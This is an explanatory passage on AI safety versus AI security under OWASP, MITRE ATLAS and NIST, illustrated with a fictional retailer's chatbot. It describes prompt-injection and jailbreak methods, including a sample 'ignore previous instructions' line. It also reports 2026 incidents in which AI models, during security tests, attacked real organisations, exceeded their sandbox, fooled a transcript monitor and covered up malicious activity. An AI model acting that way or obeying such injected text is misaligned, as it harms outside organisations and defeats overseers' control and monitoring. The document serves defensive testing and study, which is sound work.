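# AI safety and AI security in the OWASP LLM Top 10, MITRE ATLAS and the NIST AI Risk Management Framework

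## The three documents and the applications they cover

A large language model (LLM) is a program trained on huge amounts of text to continue whatever text it receives. An LLM application is software built around one, such as a shop's website chatbot or a tool that summarises email. These applications fail in ways that ordinary software does not. One may give a customer dangerous advice, which is broadly an AI safety problem. A stranger may also use a cleverly worded message to get someone else's order history, which is broadly a problem of AI security. Testers have to sort the failures they find because the two kinds need different tests, teams and fixes, but many real cases are hard to classify.

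Three public documents guide most of this work. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation, publishes a ranked list of ten risks. MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, maintains ATLAS, a catalogue of the ways attackers target AI systems. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, publishes a voluntary framework for managing AI risk. All three are easier to follow with a specific application in mind.

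### The parts of an LLM application

Larkfield, a fictional online retailer, sells kitchen goods and runs a support assistant on its website. The assistant reads Larkfield's help pages and customers' messages, looks up orders and issues refunds. A signed-in customer writes that a kettle arrived cracked and asks for a refund.

Larkfield's own code receives the message before the model does and builds a long piece of text around it. The system prompt comes first and contains the developer's standing instructions, which are to be polite, discuss only Larkfield's products and refund damaged goods up to £50. The customer normally never sees it. Descriptions of the tools the model may call come next, followed by the earlier part of the conversation and the new message. OWASP now calls the parts that users are not meant to see "hidden context". SC Media's *OWASP updates Top 10 security risks for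 LLM applications* reports that OWASP advises developers to assume outsiders could discover all of it, and to keep passwords and other secrets out.

The code also adds passages from the help pages. It chooses them by converting the customer's question into a list of numbers (an embedding) that represents its meaning and finding the stored passages whose numbers are closest. Fetching documents for a model to answer from is called retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. In Infosecurity Magazine's *OWASP Warns of Growing Data Exposure Risk from AI*, Steve Wilson, who founded the OWASP list, described some form of RAG as the default design for business applications.

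The model takes in all this text and produces more. The new text may be an answer for the customer or a request, in a fixed format, to use a tool, such as one that looks up order 4417. The model can't access the order database directly, so Larkfield's code picks out the request, runs the lookup, adds the result to the text and calls the model again. The model may then produce a refund request and, in the round after that, a message telling the customer that the money is on its way. An application that chooses and carries out actions through tools in this way is an agent, and Larkfield's assistant is a simple one.

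Two further parts are easy to overlook: the user account under which each tool runs and the display. If the lookup tool uses the customer's own account, it can return only that customer's orders. If it uses a general Larkfield account with access to every order, only the model's output determines whether one customer sees another's address. The display can leak data if the customer's browser shows any picture that a reply links to. OWASP's *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection* describes a user who asks a model to summarise a web page that contains hidden instructions. The model's summary includes an image link, which leaks the private conversation to an outsider. The user doesn't have to click the link, because the browser fetches the picture automatically and the picture's address can contain the stolen text.

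Larkfield rents its model from a supplier, so it has no control over the model's training data. *OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications*, a diagram of such a system by the security company Palo Alto Networks, shows training data separately from the application, the model, the retrieval data and the tools. A retailer like Larkfield can test those other components directly, but it mostly has to rely on what the supplier tells it about the training data.

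### Prompt injection, jailbreaks and red teaming

Prompt injection is text that changes a model's behaviour in ways the application's developer did not intend. It is direct when it arrives in the user's own message. For example, a Larkfield customer tells the assistant to forget its instructions and answer in rhyme, and its next reply about descaling a kettle rhymes. An injection is indirect when it arrives through a document, a web page or a tool result. If someone adds a line to a help page telling any AI system to end its replies with the word "marmalade", the assistant may start doing so for customers who have never seen that line.

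The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre's *Artificial Intelligence Prompt Injection* defines prompt injection as involving an attacker who crafts the text. OWASP's 2025 definition is wider and includes accidents. In one of its scenarios, a company puts an instruction in a job advert to catch applications written by AI. An applicant who does not know about the instruction asks a model to improve a résumé for the job and sets off the detector, although nobody attacked the model. At Larkfield, a help-page author might write "always tell customers to telephone" as a note to human staff, and the assistant might then refuse to help anyone in the chat. The wider definition suits testers better because the fault in the application is the same whoever wrote the text, but under it the label "prompt injection" does not by itself establish that a security incident took place.

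A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to ignore its own rules about what it may produce. If the supplier trained Larkfield's model never to swear, a customer who gets it to swear by asking for a foul-mouthed pirate's dialogue has jailbroken it. The limerick was not a jailbreak because it overrode only Larkfield's instructions. OWASP's 2025 edition treats jailbreaking as a form of prompt injection, while ATLAS lists them separately. According to SC Media, OWASP's 2023 edition described prompt injection as something close to jailbreaking, and the 2025 edition distinguished more clearly between direct and indirect injection. Older reports may therefore use "prompt injection" for what a tester would now record as a jailbreak.

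Red teaming means testing a system by trying to make it fail, as an attacker or a careless user might. A Larkfield tester could plant the "marmalade" line in a private copy of the help pages, ask the assistant twenty ordinary questions and count the replies that end with the word. If this harmless line can change how a reply ends, the tester has good reason to check whether a harmful one can trigger a refund.

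### Why a model cannot reliably separate instructions from data

Decades ago, programmers solved a problem that looks much the same. Many websites pass what a visitor types to a database, using a command language called SQL. If the code pastes the visitor's words straight into a command, the visitor can type a fragment of SQL and the database will run it. The solution is a parameterised query, in which the code sends the database a command with a blank in it and sends the visitor's words separately to fill the blank. The database interprets the command before it handles the words, so the words can never become part of the command.

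A language model receives the system prompt, the customer's message, the help pages and the tool results in one stream, with no separate place for the customer's words. Software cuts the stream into tokens, which are short chunks of text, and the model calculates from the whole sequence which token is likely to come next. Respan's *OWASP LLM Top 10* (2026), an article from a company that sells AI testing tools, notes that OWASP concedes in its 2026 entry on prompt injection that there is no clean equivalent to a parameterised query.

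*Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, a December 2025 post by David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter's system that scores CVs. The developer instructs the model to judge whether a CV meets the requirements. A candidate hides a line in the CV telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the application. The recruiter would treat the developer's text as an instruction and the candidate's as material to be judged, but the model receives both as tokens, and either can shape its output.

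Developers have partial remedies for prompt injection. They can put markers around outside material, and David C cites work at Microsoft in which this made injection harder. Model makers can also train their models to prioritize the developer's instructions over anything in a document that looks like an instruction. But the markers are tokens in the same stream as the outside material, and training only makes the model less likely to follow a planted instruction. Filters that block known phrases work less well, because an attacker can keep rewording the same request.

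David C concludes that nobody may ever fix prompt injection in the way that parameterised queries fixed SQL injection, but OWASP's 2025 entry calls it unclear whether foolproof prevention exists. David C's view depends on how current models work, so it might not apply to a different kind of model. The disagreement makes little difference to someone building an application today. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026) summarises the advice in OWASP's newest edition, which is to design the system assuming that the model's instruction boundary will eventually fail, and to limit what the model can do and where its output can go. At Larkfield, a £50 refund limit in the system prompt will probably hold most of the time, but putting the limit in the code that pays refunds will enforce it whatever text the model produces.

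### Who writes the documents, and how

**OWASP** is a foundation that dates from 2004 and publishes free guidance on software security. Software developers know it best for its list of ten risks to web applications. Volunteers began the LLM list in 2023 and wrote the 2025 edition through brainstorming sessions, votes and feedback from practitioners (OWASP, 2024). When that edition was released, the project had more than 500 contributing experts. Its first sponsors included Lakera, HiddenLayer and Palo Alto Networks, which all sell products for securing AI. OWASP calls the project industry-neutral, but its sponsors have an interest in which risks look urgent.

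For the 2026 edition, the project gathered records of 7,714 incidents from public databases of software vulnerabilities and AI harms, and found 6,639 of them detailed enough to classify. According to Respan, these records counted for a quarter of the ranking and the practitioners' vote for three quarters. Wilson told ReversingLabs, another security company, that the project had never before had enough data to influence the decision. Practitioners ranked prompt injection first, but it would have missed the top ten on incident counts alone. OWASP's explanation is that teams work hard to defend against it, so fewer successful attacks reach a public database. That is plausible, but practitioners might also overrate the risk, and the question cannot be settled by counting public reports. The ranking is best taken as informed opinion combined with some evidence.

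The new edition of the LLM Top 10 is for developers, architects, security teams and security executives (OWASP, 2026). A companion list, the Top 10 for Agentic Applications, announced in December 2025, covers systems in which the model acts through tools and keeps memory between sessions. Larkfield's assistant answers questions and also pays out money, so its testers need both lists.

MITRE modelled ATLAS (Adversarial Threat Landscape for Artificial-Intelligence Systems) on ATT&CK, its older catalogue of how intruders break into ordinary computer networks. When the ATLAS website opened in June 2021, it listed 16 tactics (an attacker's immediate goals) and 30 techniques (ways of reaching those goals). MITRE took 14 of the tactics from ATT&CK (MITRE, 2021). By September 2025, ATLAS had 66 techniques, according to MITRE's *Updates* (2025). Outsiders supply some of the material. For example,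 the security company Zenity worked with MITRE on techniques for attacking AI agents.

The entries in ATLAS come from observed attacks and realistic demonstrations by red teams, according to the description reproduced in Civic Tech Field Guide's *MITRE ATLAS™*. A listed technique may therefore never have been used by a criminal, and since 2025 MITRE has marked how strong the evidence for each one is. The natural readers are security teams that already work with ATT&CK. MITRE has also begun to turn the catalogue into practice attacks, and the first scenarios in its *Secure AI v2 Release* (2026) included prompt injection against organisations' chatbots, which is close to Larkfield's situation. In MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026), the data file behind the catalogue, every tactic's description begins "The adversary is". ATLAS has no entry for a case where Larkfield's assistant misreads a help page and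 refunds the wrong customer with no attacker involved.

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF) is the broadest of the three documents. Congress directed NIST to produce it in the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020. According to NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023), the agency issued a formal request for information, held three workshops and took public comments on a concept paper and two drafts. The framework is meant for organisations of any size or industry that design, develop, deploy or use AI, and it covers harm to individuals and society as well as to the organisation. It contains no list of attacks to try. Larkfield can use it for questions that a tester cannot settle alone, such as how many wrong refunds the company will tolerate and who answers for them. A companion document, the Generative AI Profile, applies the framework to systems that produce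 text, images and other content.

None of the three documents is legally binding, though Respan points out that auditors and corporate buyers treat OWASP's material as a baseline. The documents also refer to one another. OWASP (2026) says its new edition maps its ten risks to NIST's guidance and ATLAS more extensively.

### Versions and dates

| Document | Version | Date | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
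| OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications | 2025 edition | 17 November 2024 | Replaced, still widely cited |
| OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications | 2026 edition | 3 August 2026 | Current |
| MITRE ATLAS | Release 2026.07 | July 2026, going by the release number | Updated several times a year |
| NIST AI RMF | 1.0 | 26 January 2023 | In use, revision under way |
| NIST Generative AI Profile | NIST-AI-600-1 | 26 July 2024 | Companion to AI RMF 1.0 |
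| NIST profile for critical infrastructure | Concept note | 7 April 2026 | Profile still to come |

A tester should give the edition with every reference, because the entries change. In OWASP's 2025 edition, LLM06 meant excessive agency, which is giving a model more functions, permissions or autonomy than its job needs. OWASP renumbered most of its list in 2026, and LLM06 now means unbounded consumption, or uncontrolled use of computing resources. ATLAS changes more often, with five updates between March and October 2025.

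NIST's revision may change the framework's content as well as its numbering. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. NIST was still working on the new text in August 2026. OWASP has moved misinformation up its list, from ninth place to seventh. If NIST carries out the instruction, a Larkfield tester who catches the assistant inventing a returns policy can file the failure under OWASP's misinformation heading but may no longer find the term in NIST's framework.

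## Deciding whether a failure concerns safety or security

A Larkfield tester records three failures. The assistant tells a customer that a pressure cooker is safe to open straight off the hob. It reveals another customer's address because of a line that a stranger slipped into a help page. It also refunds forty orders that nobody asked it to refund. Most people would call the pressure cooker advice a safety failure and the leaked address a security failure. The refunds are harder to classify, because nobody attacked the assistant and nobody got hurt, but Larkfield has lost money. There are at least three published ways to distinguish safety from security, and they classify the refunds differently.

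### Three places to draw the line

Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025), in *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, sort failures by intent. They define AI safety as a system's capacity to avoid unintended harm to people, environments or institutions, even when its inputs, goals, training data or surroundings are uncertain. They define AI security as its capacity to withstand deliberate attacks while preserving the three traditional properties of information security: confidentiality (only authorised people can read the data), integrity (nobody has tampered with the data or the system) and availability (the system works when people need it). In this scheme, a security problem requires an asset worth attacking, a weakness, and an adversary who means to exploit it. The forty refunds involve an asset and a weakness but no adversary, so they count as a safety failure.

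Lin and colleagues explain the difference between safety and security with a message that Alice sends to Bob. Noise on the line may corrupt the message, so Alice also sends a checksum, a short number calculated from the message with a public formula. Bob applies the same formula to what he receives, and if his number differs from Alice's, he knows that something changed. A checksum doesn't protect against Eve, who wants to alter the message, because she can use the public formula to calculate a matching checksum for her own version and send Bob both. Alice can stop her by using a message authentication code, a similar number whose calculation also needs a secret key. Only Alice and Bob have the key, so Eve cannot produce a valid code for her version.

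Bob ends up with a wrong message either way, but Alice has to know the cause to choose the right protection. An instruction in Larkfield's system prompt not to reveal other people's addresses resembles a checksum because it prevents most accidental leaks but a determined customer can work around it. The analogy is imperfect because an authentication code also detects noise, so Alice could use it for both purposes, whereas LLM applications have no single measure that serves both. For example, keeping every stranger out of Larkfield's order database would not stop the assistant from giving bad advice about pressure cookers.

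OWASP's *GenAI Red Teaming Guide* (2025), a testing manual separate from the Top 10, sorts problems by whom they affect. Its three categories are safety "of the users", security "of the operator" and trust "by the users". The refunds now count as a security failure, because Larkfield is the operator and bears the loss. Trust covers failures that hurt nobody directly, such as when the assistant invents a returns policy and customers stop believing what it tells them. Elsewhere in the guide, however, OWASP treats safety as the whole field and cybersecurity as one of its specialisms.

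The widest definition of safety comes from the International AI Safety Report, published in January 2025 by a group of experts led by Yoshua Bengio. As Lin and colleagues quote it, safety includes preventing AI from "being used for nefarious purposes". Security is narrower and means resilience to technical interference, such as cyberattacks or leaks of a model's source code. Using a model to write scam emails is therefore a safety problem under the report's definition, whereas Lin and colleagues put intentional misuse under security. They trace the broad usage to the field's origins. From the mid-2000s, people working on AI safety worried mainly about hypothetical, extremely powerful future systems, and "safety" meant protecting humanity from them. As AI spread into ordinary products, some researchers kept the word but extended it to most of the harm that AI might do.

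Other sources also disagree about how safety and security relate. *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* (Qi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) cites researchers who treat security problems as part of safety, and a security specialist who treats safety as part of security. NIST's framework lists the two as separate characteristics of trustworthy AI.

### Six cases

The table applies each definition to six failures. Lin and colleagues discuss four of them (the medical advice, the jailbreak, the data leak and the poisoned training data), and the other entries follow from the wording of the definitions. The last row covers incidents disclosed in 2026 in which Anthropic models broke into real organisations' systems during security tests.

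| Case | By intent | By who is protected | By scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model invents medical advice | Safety | Safety: the user is at risk | Safety |
| A user jailbreaks a model to get dangerous instructions | Security: the user attacks the safeguards | Unclear: the likely victims are outsiders | Safety: malicious use |
| A hidden instruction makes a model leak customer data | Security, if someone planted it for that purpose | Both: customers lose privacy and the operator suffers a breach | Security: interference with the system |
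| An agent deletes a database unprompted | Safety: nobody attacked | Security: the operator loses its data | Safety |
| Someone poisons a model's training data | Security | Either, depending on whom the altered model harms | Security, and safety if the altered model harms people |
| Anthropic's models enter outside organisations' systems | Safety: no human attacker | Unclear: the victims were neither users nor operator | Safety |

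Only the medical advice gets the same label in every column. The jailbreak is a security failure when judged by intent, because the user set out to defeat the model's rules, but a safety failure when judged by scope, because the scope of safety includes malicious use. It doesn't fit clearly into OWASP's division, because the user got what they wanted, the operator's systems are intact, and the people in danger may never have used the application.

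Qi and colleagues describe a related dispute over whether jailbreaks matter. Critics pointed out that jailbroken models tended to give naive and impractical answers about building a bomb, so the practical hazard was small. A security specialist can reply that the guardrail is a property of the system, and that breaking it is a failure even if the answer is useless. The critics were describing the models of 2024, and their argument gets weaker as models become more capable. The security argument is a more reliable basis for a tester's records because it does not depend on the quality of the answer.

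The deleted database is a safety failure by one criterion and a security failure by another. Suppose Larkfield tells an agent to clear out old test orders, and it deletes the live ones as well. Nobody attacked the system, so judged by intent, this is a safety failure. Qi and colleagues list such side effects, where a system does damage while reaching its goal, among the classic safety problems. But the loss falls on Larkfield, the operator, and OWASP's guide classifies harm to the operator as a security issue. The Top 10 avoids the choice by naming a cause that both kinds of failure share, excessive agency.

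Intent can be hard to establish when training data is at fault. If the assistant gives a dangerously low cooking temperature for chicken, the cause may be a saboteur who poisoned the training data or a careless recipe site. The answer is the same either way, and Larkfield cannot inspect the data. Prompt injection can also be accidental. Even when a tester knows who typed the words, the motive may be unclear. Qi and colleagues mention people who feed a system hostile inputs out of curiosity or for amusement, as users did with Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that failed in 2016. The intent test is the clearest of the three in principle, but often the hardest to apply. OWASP's test is easier to use because a tester can usually see who was harmed, but it gives no clear answer when the victim is a bystander.

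### What each field overlooks

Qi and colleagues focus more on what people miss when they think only about safety or only about security than on which label is right. They argue that the two fields developed around different threat models, meaning accounts of who or what might cause harm and how. Safety researchers have mostly considered accidents, and security researchers deliberate attacks.

Let L(x) be the harm that follows when an application receives input x. The usual goal of safety work is to reduce the average of L(x) over the inputs people are likely to send. The goal of security work is to reduce the maximum of L(x) over every input an attacker could choose. The maximum can be far higher than the average. In Qi and colleagues' example, a fault that occurs by accident once in a million times may occur every time for an attacker who controls the trigger. If Larkfield handles 200,000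 chats a year, a phrase that causes a wrong refund once in a million chats will lead to about one wrong refund every five years, but a customer who discovers the phrase can get a refund in every chat.

Someone who looks only at average behavior will therefore miss failures that an attacker can cause. Qi and colleagues give the example of training models to refuse dangerous requests. The developer collects a large set of forbidden requests and adjusts the model until it rarely complies with them. This works well for ordinary users but not against attackers who reword their requests. Qi and colleagues also counted words in a technical report on one of Meta's Llama models and found "safety" 299 times and "security" five times, none of them about AI security. The count is weak evidence that safety work can overlook security, and medical devices are a better example. American manufacturers already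 had to manage safety risks when the Food and Drug Administration issued guidance in 2014 to make sure that they considered cybersecurity too. Congress passed a law requiring it in 2022.

Security specialists tend to make the opposite mistake. They dismiss a defence once a single attack gets past it, and so may discard something that prevents accidents. Qi and colleagues cite a 2019 study of image-recognition systems, in which a defence that attackers had already beaten still made the system more reliable on images with ordinary corruption. Similarly, a determined person can remove an invisible watermark from AI-generated text by rewording it, but the watermark still identifies text from the many people who don't try to hide its origin. The two aims can also conflict, because training a model on hostile inputs can make it harder to fool but less accurate on normal ones.

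The usual objection to drawing a firm line is that many failures involve both safety and security. In Axios' *Untangling safety from AI security is tough, experts say*, Chris Sestito, who runs the security company HiddenLayer, warned against flippantly sorting one problem as bias and another as content. Suppose a stranger edits Larkfield's help page to say that the pressure cooker's lid can come off at once, the assistant repeats this and a customer is scalded. A security breach has then led to an injury. Qi and colleagues describe how security failures can cause safety failures in this way, and Lin and colleagues add that a safety problem can also create a security problem, as when someone exploits a model's predictable bias to spread disinformation.

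If Larkfield files the scalding under security alone, its engineers will restore the page and restrict who can edit it. Nobody may ask why the assistant passed on plainly dangerous advice, and an employee's typing error could cause the same injury next month. This is a stronger objection to the intent test than to the view of Qi and colleagues, who want people to examine every system for both safety and security and accept that the boundary between them is unclear. The distinction works well as a reminder of what to look for, but badly as a way to assign each finding to a single category.

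### The 2026 incidents and the model as adversary

AI developers measure how well their models can hack by giving them practice targets. In a typical exercise, called capture the flag, the model has to break into a machine and retrieve hidden information. Anthropic ran such exercises in an environment that an outside partner had built. It told its Claude models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the internet open. According to Anthropic, four models entered real organisations' systems as a result, over seven runs. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional target, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed, then entered a security company's database.

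Anthropic changed its verdict twice in six weeks. In *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July before the fourth case came to light, it judged the events closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment. Alignment here means whether a model reliably acts as its developers intend, including by respecting limits. Anthropic conceded that there was no "perfectly sharp distinction" between the two kinds of failure. By 31 August, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it blamed a failure of operational security and two alignment problems. On 9 September it called the models' behaviour misaligned. It identified biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way justifies carrying on, and recklessness in pursuing the task. It also regretted making strong claims about the models' beliefs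 based on what they had written.

The final change was based on experiments in which researchers restarted the models from points in the recorded sessions and altered the evidence in front of them. Mythos 5 had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation, so clearer signs of a real environment should have stopped it, but it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Opus 4.7 had recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise included it. It went ahead much less often when researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. A single label for the incidents would hide this difference in how the models responded to evidence.

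The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* pointed out that one partner had built all the environments, and blamed the supply chain for tests rather than four separate model failures. That explains how the models reached the internet, and Anthropic agrees that proper isolation would have prevented the incidents. But models behaved very differently in the same setting. In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. Those rates probably overstate the danger, because an automated tester was trying to provoke bad behaviour and models that treated the setting as fake were right. Even so, the gap between the models is too large for the environment to explain. Anthropic has agreed to an independent investigation by METR, which evaluates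 AI models.

The incidents are a good test of the advice in OWASP's red-teaming guide to expand the definition of adversary to include the model itself and its output. The guide uses "adversary" loosely, since one of its examples of a model "attacking" users is a model that unintentionally gives a developer insecure code. Lin and colleagues reserve the word for those who intend harm, such as hackers, criminal organisations, state-sponsored actors and malicious insiders.

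The advice holds up well as a rule for designing systems. Anthropic checked whether one of its monitors, an automated system that reads transcripts and flags dangerous actions, would have caught Mythos 5. It flagged about 1% of the model's actions, because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to treat everything as simulated. Without that reasoning, it flagged about 50%. A team that regarded the model as a possible adversary would not have let the monitor rely so heavily on the model's own account. After an incident in its own tests, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, similarly wrote that test environments must prevent harm whether or not models behave as expected (AISI, 2026).

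Calling the model an "adversary" explains Anthropic's four cases poorly, because Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task, no coordination between models and no attempt to evade oversight. Its fixes also support this conclusion. Anthropic now asks outside testers to phrase limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", whereas the earlier prompts only described the environment. Such an instruction would be pointless against a real adversary, but it may well help with a model that pursues its task too persistently.

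AISI's own case is harder to classify. In July 2026, the institute ran a test 122 times across several models and deliberately allowed internet access. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 19 unsanctioned actions in ten of those runs, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst sequence, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented people to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. When someone publicly challenged the code, the model edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but the cover-up is hard to describe as an ordinary accident.

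In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) reran the scenario in simulation for AISI. Mythos 5 frequently attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. The researchers recommend that testers treat such conduct as important evidence of an alignment failure even when the model has written that the setting is simulated. AISI had declared a security incident on the day it found the activity, then studied it as an alignment failure too. Investigating a mixed case in both ways is probably right, since each inquiry can reveal causes that the other would miss.

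Larkfield can follow OWASP's advice without settling what a model intends, because a refund limit in its payment code holds either way.

### What depends on the label

Whether a failure is labeled safety or security often determines who has to fix it. OWASP expects specialists in responsible AI to handle bias and toxic output, and cybersecurity specialists to handle poisoned data, backdoors and ways around a system's controls. Anthropic's response to the 2026 incidents needed both kinds of work. For security, it moved high-risk tests into stronger isolation and built a program that blocks attempts to escape a test environment as they happen. For alignment, it examined training tasks that a model could pass by cheating. In one experiment, its researchers deliberately trained a model on 80 environments with such flaws. In simulations, that model broke out of its test environment and attacked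 other systems, which none of the company's public models did to the same degree. Better isolation would have contained the model but would not have reduced its tendency to attack.

Larkfield would need to split its response to a deleted database in a similar way. The security team can take away the agent's permission to delete live orders. Someone else has to find out why the agent treated live orders as test data, because the same mistake could lead it to email the wrong customers, and removing the deletion permission would not prevent that.

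The label also affects which test a team runs and how it interprets the result. For a safety failure, a tester wants to know how often it happens in ordinary use, so it makes sense to start with a representative set of customer questions. If three answers in a thousand are wrong, Larkfield can decide whether that rate is acceptable for the subject. For a security failure, one successful attack may be enough to show that a defence is inadequate, because an attacker will repeat whatever works. A team that applies the safety standard to an injection attack might be reassured by a 0.1% success rate and overlook that an attacker can reuse the one message that worked.

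Whether a failure is classed as safety or security may also affect whether the person who reports it gets paid. Companies offer bug bounties to outsiders who report flaws, and each company's rules determine which flaws qualify. A programme limited to security vulnerabilities might pay for a report of a hidden instruction that exposes customers' addresses but reject a report of invented medical advice, even though the advice could do more harm. Axios suggested that the security issues companies prioritise in their bounties would be one of the clearer signs of what they care about. Outside testers should read the rules before choosing what to look for, and companies that want reports of safety failures should say so in their rules.

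Legal responsibility is less settled. Qi and colleagues compare two companies under US law. The first installs no guardrails, and a court could find it liable when its model's failure causes harm. The second follows best practice, but a user bypasses its guardrails to do harm, which may break the causal link between the company and the damage. Qi and colleagues stress that the law on AI liability is still unclear, and the lack of an agreed standard for defending against attacks adds to the uncertainty. Even so, the possible difference in liability gives a company a motive to describe a failure as an attack, so testers should be wary of a label that benefits whoever chose it.

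Governments have changed their labels too. In February 2025 the UK renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. In June the US Commerce Department renamed NIST's AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The wording can matter in diplomacy. Qi and colleagues note that Chinese and Russian each have a single word for safety and security, so an agreement on "AI safety" may cover more or less than one side supposes. In earlier talks on nuclear weapons, the United States often found safety techniques easier to share than security techniques, because sharing security techniques could expose weaknesses in its own systems.

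Experts who spoke to Axios around the time of the British change disagreed about how much it would matter. Sestito doubted that the new names would have much effect on regulation, because he thought earlier efforts had been largely ineffective. He worried that people would come to see AI safety as a form of censorship. Others feared that a narrower approach would leave out ethical concerns such as biased decisions. Dane Sherrets of HackerOne, a company that runs bug bounties, thought that some of the UK's safety work was continuing, including efforts to stop AI from generating child sexual abuse material. The British institute has since studied more than attacks by people. Its October 2026 study of Mythos 5 investigated how the model behaved when nobody had told it to do harm.

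## Setting scope and risk tolerance with the NIST framework

Before Larkfield's testers try to break the assistant, someone has to decide which parts they will test, who could be harmed by a failure and how much failure the company can accept. NIST's AI Risk Management Framework suits this work better than OWASP's list or ATLAS because it covers who makes these decisions as well as what can go wrong.

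### Safe, secure and resilient

NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), the chapter of version 1.0 that defines the framework's terms, lists seven characteristics of a trustworthy AI system. Two of them, "safe" and "secure and resilient", matter most for sorting failures. "Valid and reliable", meaning the system does its intended job consistently, is the base for all the others. The remaining four are accountability and transparency, explanations people can follow, privacy protection, and fairness, which includes controlling harmful bias. NIST expects conflicts between the characteristics and warns that a highly secure but unfair system is still undesirable.

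Under NIST's definition, which comes from an international technical standard, a safe system does not endanger "human life, health, property, or the environment" under defined conditions. A secure system maintains confidentiality, integrity and availability by preventing unauthorised access and use. A resilient system withstands unexpected events and changes, or at least degrades "safely and gracefully". NIST treats resilience as part of security, along with measures to avoid, protect against, respond to and recover from attacks.

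Two of Larkfield's three failures are easy to classify under these definitions. The pressure cooker advice endangers health, so it is a safety failure. The leaked address breaches confidentiality, so it is a security failure, and it also counts against the privacy characteristic. The forty unrequested refunds are probably a safety failure, because money is property and nobody gained unauthorised access. This stretches the definition slightly, since engineers who write about danger to property usually mean fires and collisions.

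The phrase "under defined conditions" allows the conditions to be defined too narrowly. If Larkfield defines them as ordinary customers asking about kitchen goods, a manager could argue that a help page edited by a stranger falls outside them, so the scalding it causes is not a safety failure. Testers should therefore make sure the scope document lists hostile text in any source the assistant reads among the conditions.

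The boundary between safety and security is also unclear when people misuse a system. NIST extends resilience to "unexpected or adversarial use (or abuse or misuse) of the model or data". If a customer gets Larkfield's assistant to write scam emails, the assistant has failed to be resilient in this sense, even though no data has leaked and every component still works. This is also a safety failure if someone loses their savings because of the emails.

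Toxic and false output don't fit well under "safe" or "secure". An assistant that insults a customer doesn't endanger anyone's life, health or property, or expose any data. The insult might count as unfair if it targets a particular group, but other rude replies have no obvious place among the seven characteristics. An invented returns policy is easier to place because NIST puts accuracy under "valid and reliable". A team that tests only for safety and security could miss both failures, so Larkfield should also list accuracy and tone in its scope.

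### From Govern to Manage

NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) divides risk management into four functions called Govern, Map, Measure and Manage. These contain 72 numbered outcomes, or subcategories, which NIST does not intend as a checklist. Organisations may choose the ones they need. NIST expects most users to set up Govern first, then start with Map, continue to Measure or Manage, and repeat the process as the system changes. None of the subcategories mentions red teaming, so testers have to work out which ones their results belong under.

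Govern covers rules and responsibilities. Under Govern 1.3, an organisation sets up a way to decide how much risk management a system needs, based on the organisation's risk tolerance. Govern 2.3 makes executives responsible for decisions about AI risk, and Govern 4.3 covers practices for testing, identifying incidents and sharing information. Under Govern 6.2, the organisation prepares contingency plans in case a high-risk system from another company fails. At Larkfield, a director would decide whether the refund tool is worth its risks; a tester can inform that decision but should not have to make it. The support team would also need a way to handle requests when the supplier's model is down.

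Map establishes the context. Larkfield would record the assistant's purpose, its users and its setting (Map 1.1), its risk tolerances (Map 1.5), the risks in components from other companies (Map 4.1) and the likelihood and size of each possible impact (Map 5.1). NIST suggests drawing on past uses of similar systems and public incident reports to estimate the impacts. By the end of Map, an organisation should know enough to make a first decision about whether to go ahead. Larkfield might conclude that the assistant should answer questions and look up orders but leave refunds to staff.

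The Measure function contains the outcomes closest to a tester's work, and its wording is stricter for safety than for security. Under Measure 2.6, the organisation regularly evaluates the system for safety risks and demonstrates that it is safe, that the remaining risk "does not exceed the risk tolerance" and that it can fail safely. Under Measure 2.7, security and resilience need only be "evaluated and documented". A team could meet the literal wording of Measure 2.7 by recording that every prompt injection it tried had worked. Larkfield should apply the stricter safety wording to security as well, and write a risk tolerance for both.

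Other parts of Measure protect against choosing tests for convenience. Under Measure 1.1, the organisation starts with the most significant risks and documents any that it will not or cannot measure. Under Measure 1.3, regular assessments involve independent assessors or internal experts who were not front-line developers of the system. Measure 2.5 covers accuracy, 2.10 covers privacy and 2.11 covers bias, so one transcript in which the assistant reveals an address may be evidence for both 2.7 and 2.10.

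In the Manage function, the organisation acts on the results. Under Manage 1.3, it can mitigate, transfer, avoid or accept a high-priority risk. For wrong refunds, Larkfield could limit the amount the assistant can pay, insure against the loss, remove the refund tool, or accept a few mistakes. Manage 1.4 covers documenting the risk that remains for end users and for anyone who acquires the system. Under Manage 2.4, someone must have both the means and the responsibility to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. A tester can check this by asking who would turn off the refund tool on a Sunday night and having that person try to do so.

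### The twelve risks in the Generative AI Profile

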